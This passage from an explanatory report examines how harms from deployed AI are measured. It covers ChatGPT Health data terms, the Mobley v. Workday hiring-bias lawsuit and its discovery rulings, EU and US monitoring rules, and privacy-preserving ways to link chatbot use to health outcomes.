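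OpenAI can also change the terms. In July it promised not to train its models on conversations that use connected records, whatever the user's settings. Since November it may use those conversations to improve its models if the user's settings allow it, although it still rules out training on the synced records themselves. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had warned of this kind of change in January, according to EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026). She also pointed out that records lose the protection of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, when a patient passes them to ChatGPT. HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not a consumer app.

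Even a study inside OpenAI would have gaps. People who connect their records may be sicker or more careful than other users, and only some hospitals can be connected. If a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. Someone who loses trust in the chatbot after a bad experience and disconnects could therefore disappear from the study.

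### How Mobley v. Workday began

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. He and other applicants who have joined the suit allege that Workday's AI features disadvantage applicants because of race, sex, age or disability. Workday denies this, and no court has found that its software discriminates.

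A long run of rejections proves little about discrimination. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports testimony, cited by the plaintiffs, that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance independently, about 0.04% of people who applied 100 times would get no offer. For competitive jobs with a 3% chance, about 5% would get none. The plaintiffs need to show a difference between groups, which requires data on people other than themselves.

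In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which people must opt in to join (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). At this stage, she asked only whether the plaintiffs had made substantial allegations that a common policy of using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants affected them all. The only direct consequence of the ruling was that the plaintiffs could notify other applicants.

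To win, the plaintiffs have to show that the software has a significant adverse effect on applicants over 40, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the difference. The judge refused to require more evidence at the first stage because companies could then benefit from withholding documents until that stage ended.

### The data the court refused to order

On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs two categories of data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris describe the ruling in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

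The first category was data from Workday's own bias tests. The judge held that attorney-client privilege protected this data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had said publicly that it tests for bias, but she held that this did not waive the privilege. She did think the data had some value as evidence, according to Favro in *AI Governance*.

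The second category was the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. A party to a lawsuit has to produce only what it possesses or controls. According to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), Workday's contracts give the employers ownership of the data, so Workday had no right to obtain the records on demand. The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers, but some subpoenaed employers told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to work out a solution.

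She did order Workday to hand over reports about its own workforce and its compliance as a federal contractor. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so the reports may show what the company knew about differences between groups. But they cover only one of the more than 11,500 organizations that use the software.

The plaintiffs' lawyers also caused some of the delay. They received a customer list in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any employers by January, according to the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). They had also never filed the arguments that Beeler requested in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), a May 2025 order on much the same data. Judge Lin wrote that the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel".

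### What the two sides can prove so far

Most of the other recent rulings have gone against Workday, but they concern which claims may proceed. In March 2026, Lin held that federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants sue over a practice's effects without proving intent, according to HR Dive (2026). She allowed claims under California law in June and refused to let Workday immediately appeal the age ruling in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

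The plaintiffs asked in September to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. The company also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyze age, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation. If the data do lack ages, the plaintiffs cannot show an effect on older applicants without another way to tell who is older. Graduation years could serve as a rough substitute where résumés include them.

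Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look much the same whether or not the software was biased.

The 112 employers could still provide a good test if someone had the records of all their applicants. An analyst could compare them with employers that never switched on the feature, using difference-in-differences as with the staggered chatbot releases. Suppose older applicants' selection rate fell from 90% to 75% of younger applicants' rate at the 112 employers and stayed at 90% at the others. That would be strong evidence that the feature, or something introduced with it, had an effect. If the ratio did not change, Workday would have a much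 better defense.

### The case for keeping records closed

Workday's position has some merit. If courts could order companies to hand over the results of their bias tests, some companies would stop testing. Applicants gave their data to an employer, and most did not agree to let a vendor or a stranger's lawyers examine it. Publishing the details of a scoring system could also help competitors copy it and applicants game it.

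But the privilege ruling creates a bad incentive. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing to keep the results out of court. A company could then advertise that it tests its software while nobody outside can learn what the tests found. The judge upheld the privilege partly because Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator, so a law requiring companies to submit test results would make this secrecy harder to defend.

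Privacy is a good reason to restrict who sees individual records, but a weaker reason to withhold totals. The plaintiffs conceded that they did not need applicants' names. For another part of the case, the parties used an outside administrator as an intermediary. To protect its customers, Workday gave the administrator its list of employers that had enabled AI features, and the administrator used it to check which applicants could join the case. HR Dive reported this arrangement in August 2025.

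### Monitoring and reporting in the European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than US law in requiring companies to look for harm after release. Its high-risk category includes software that filters job applications, targets job advertisements or triages emergency patients. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyze performance data throughout each system's lifetime, including data from the organizations that use it.

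They must also report serious incidents, which the act defines as incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to certain harms, including death, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" matters for harms of omission. If a triage system rates a heart attack as minor and a nurse leaves the patient waiting, the delay causes the harm, but the system contributed to it.

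These duties do not yet apply to most of the systems they were written for. They were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025.

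A provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. That works when a particular patient dies after a particular error, but it would not work for the 80 excess strokes in the invented chatbot study, because nobody could say which patients had them. EU rules on medical devices handle this better by requiring manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in certain less serious incidents and expected side effects. A similar rule for AI could require companies to report an excess rate of harm even if they could not name the people affected.

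Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has also let approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines, which are those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, which include discrimination and threats to public health. Facebook and LinkedIn are designated platforms, so researchers could study who sees job advertisements across a whole platform instead of buying test advertisements. If a request would expose trade secrets, the platform can ask for changes to it.

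The right is less useful for chatbots. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold for designation. But the right begins only after designation, and it might cover only the search feature. The act also gives researchers no access to hospital or employment records, so they would have to get data on outcomes elsewhere.

### US rules on hiring and medical devices

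New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, the same comparison that underlies the four-fifths rule. The law does not cover age or disability, so these audits would not reveal the effect that the Workday collective alleges. It also doesn't require auditors to check whether the rejected applicants could have done the job.

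*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found enforcement ineffective. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Federal agencies can demand records from employers without a private lawsuit, but they have become less likely to do so in cases like Mobley's. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to stop using the disparate-impact theory, which concerns unequal effects without proof of intent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Employers still have to keep application records. CDF Labor Law warns that a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer adverse impact from an employer's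 failure to keep data on it.

Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The agency can also order follow-up studies of some devices. A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found monitoring plans for only 9% of registered AI health tools, which suggests that few companies plan such studies on their own. The true share may be higher, because the public summaries of these tools can leave plans out.

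A consumer chatbot may fall outside these rules. US law defines a medical device by its intended use, and OpenAI states that Health in ChatGPT is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". People may use it for both, but the company's stated purpose strongly influences whether the device rules apply.

### Why incident databases miss these harms

Several public databases collect cases of harm from AI. The best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely largely on news reports, so a case usually appears only after someone has noticed the harm, suspected an AI system and interested a reporter.

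The case of a chatbot user who commits a mass shooting passes all three tests within days. The ten sepsis cases in the earlier example would probably fail the first test, because each family knows only about its own. An applicant whom software ranked 301st for 300 places has even less to report.

The databases are useful for learning how particular failures happen, but they are poor evidence of how common a harm is because they don't record how many people used a system without incident. A rise in reports could come from worse systems, more users or more interest from newspapers. One entry can also represent a single person or, as in a class action against a hiring tool, millions of people.

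### What developers publish about usage

AI companies have published large studies of how people use their products. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), economists at OpenAI and several universities used language models to sort about a million messages by topic, without any researcher reading them. Anthropic's Clio, a system described in 2024, uses a model to summarize conversations, then groups similar ones and shows analysts only descriptions of groups large enough to hide any individual.

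These methods protect privacy well and can reveal uses that nobody expected. But they describe what people ask without showing what happened next, and they discard rare cases by design. If one conversation in 20,000 lacks a warning that would have saved someone's life, such conversations will form too small a group to appear in the results.

Researchers can easily look in the wrong place. OpenAI's first health feature had a separate section of the app, but by the company's own figures, more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside it. A company also decides which of its findings to publish, so a lack of bad news in its reports is weak evidence that there is none.

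*How People Use ChatGPT* did something close to outcome linkage. It joined usage data for about 130,000 users to outside information on their education and jobs, using a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people. The same arrangement could link usage data to hospital admissions.

### Linking records without exposing conversations

For the stroke study, a linkage that protects privacy could work as follows:

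1. The chatbot company reduces each conversation to a few fields, such as the date, the symptom and whether the reply advised urgent care.
2. The company and the hospitals use the same secret key to turn each person's name and date of birth into a code.
3. An independent service matches the codes without seeing any names or conversations.
4. Researchers run their analysis on the matched fields inside a secure system and take out only totals.

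Matching by code can leave a stroke out of the count when a name is misspelled, because "Ann Smith" and "Anne Smith" produce entirely different codes. Codes that tolerate spelling mistakes also reveal more about the name.

Rules against publishing small counts can also hide results. Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, does not let researchers publish counts from 1 to 10. In the invented study, that rule would hide the heart attack counts for each of the first three weeks, which serve as the negative control. The researchers could publish the monthly total of 38 instead.

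A stronger protection, called differential privacy, adds random noise to every published count. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For a count in which each person appears at most once, the usual noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 3 when ε = 0.5. The count of 120 strokes already varies by about 11 through chance, so the noise would add little uncertainty.

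Monitoring many symptom-disease pairs requires more noise for the same guarantee. If each person could appear in up to three of the published counts, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 8. The researchers could still detect the excess of strokes, but the noise would exceed the chance variation of about 6 in the count of 38 heart attacks, making the negative control much less reliable.

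With all of these methods, someone still has to read some conversations. The stroke team's clinicians have to check the classifier's output, and a developer who wants to fix a missed warning has to see what the user wrote. The team could ask for separate consent to this reading and let clinicians read the text, with names removed, inside the secure system.
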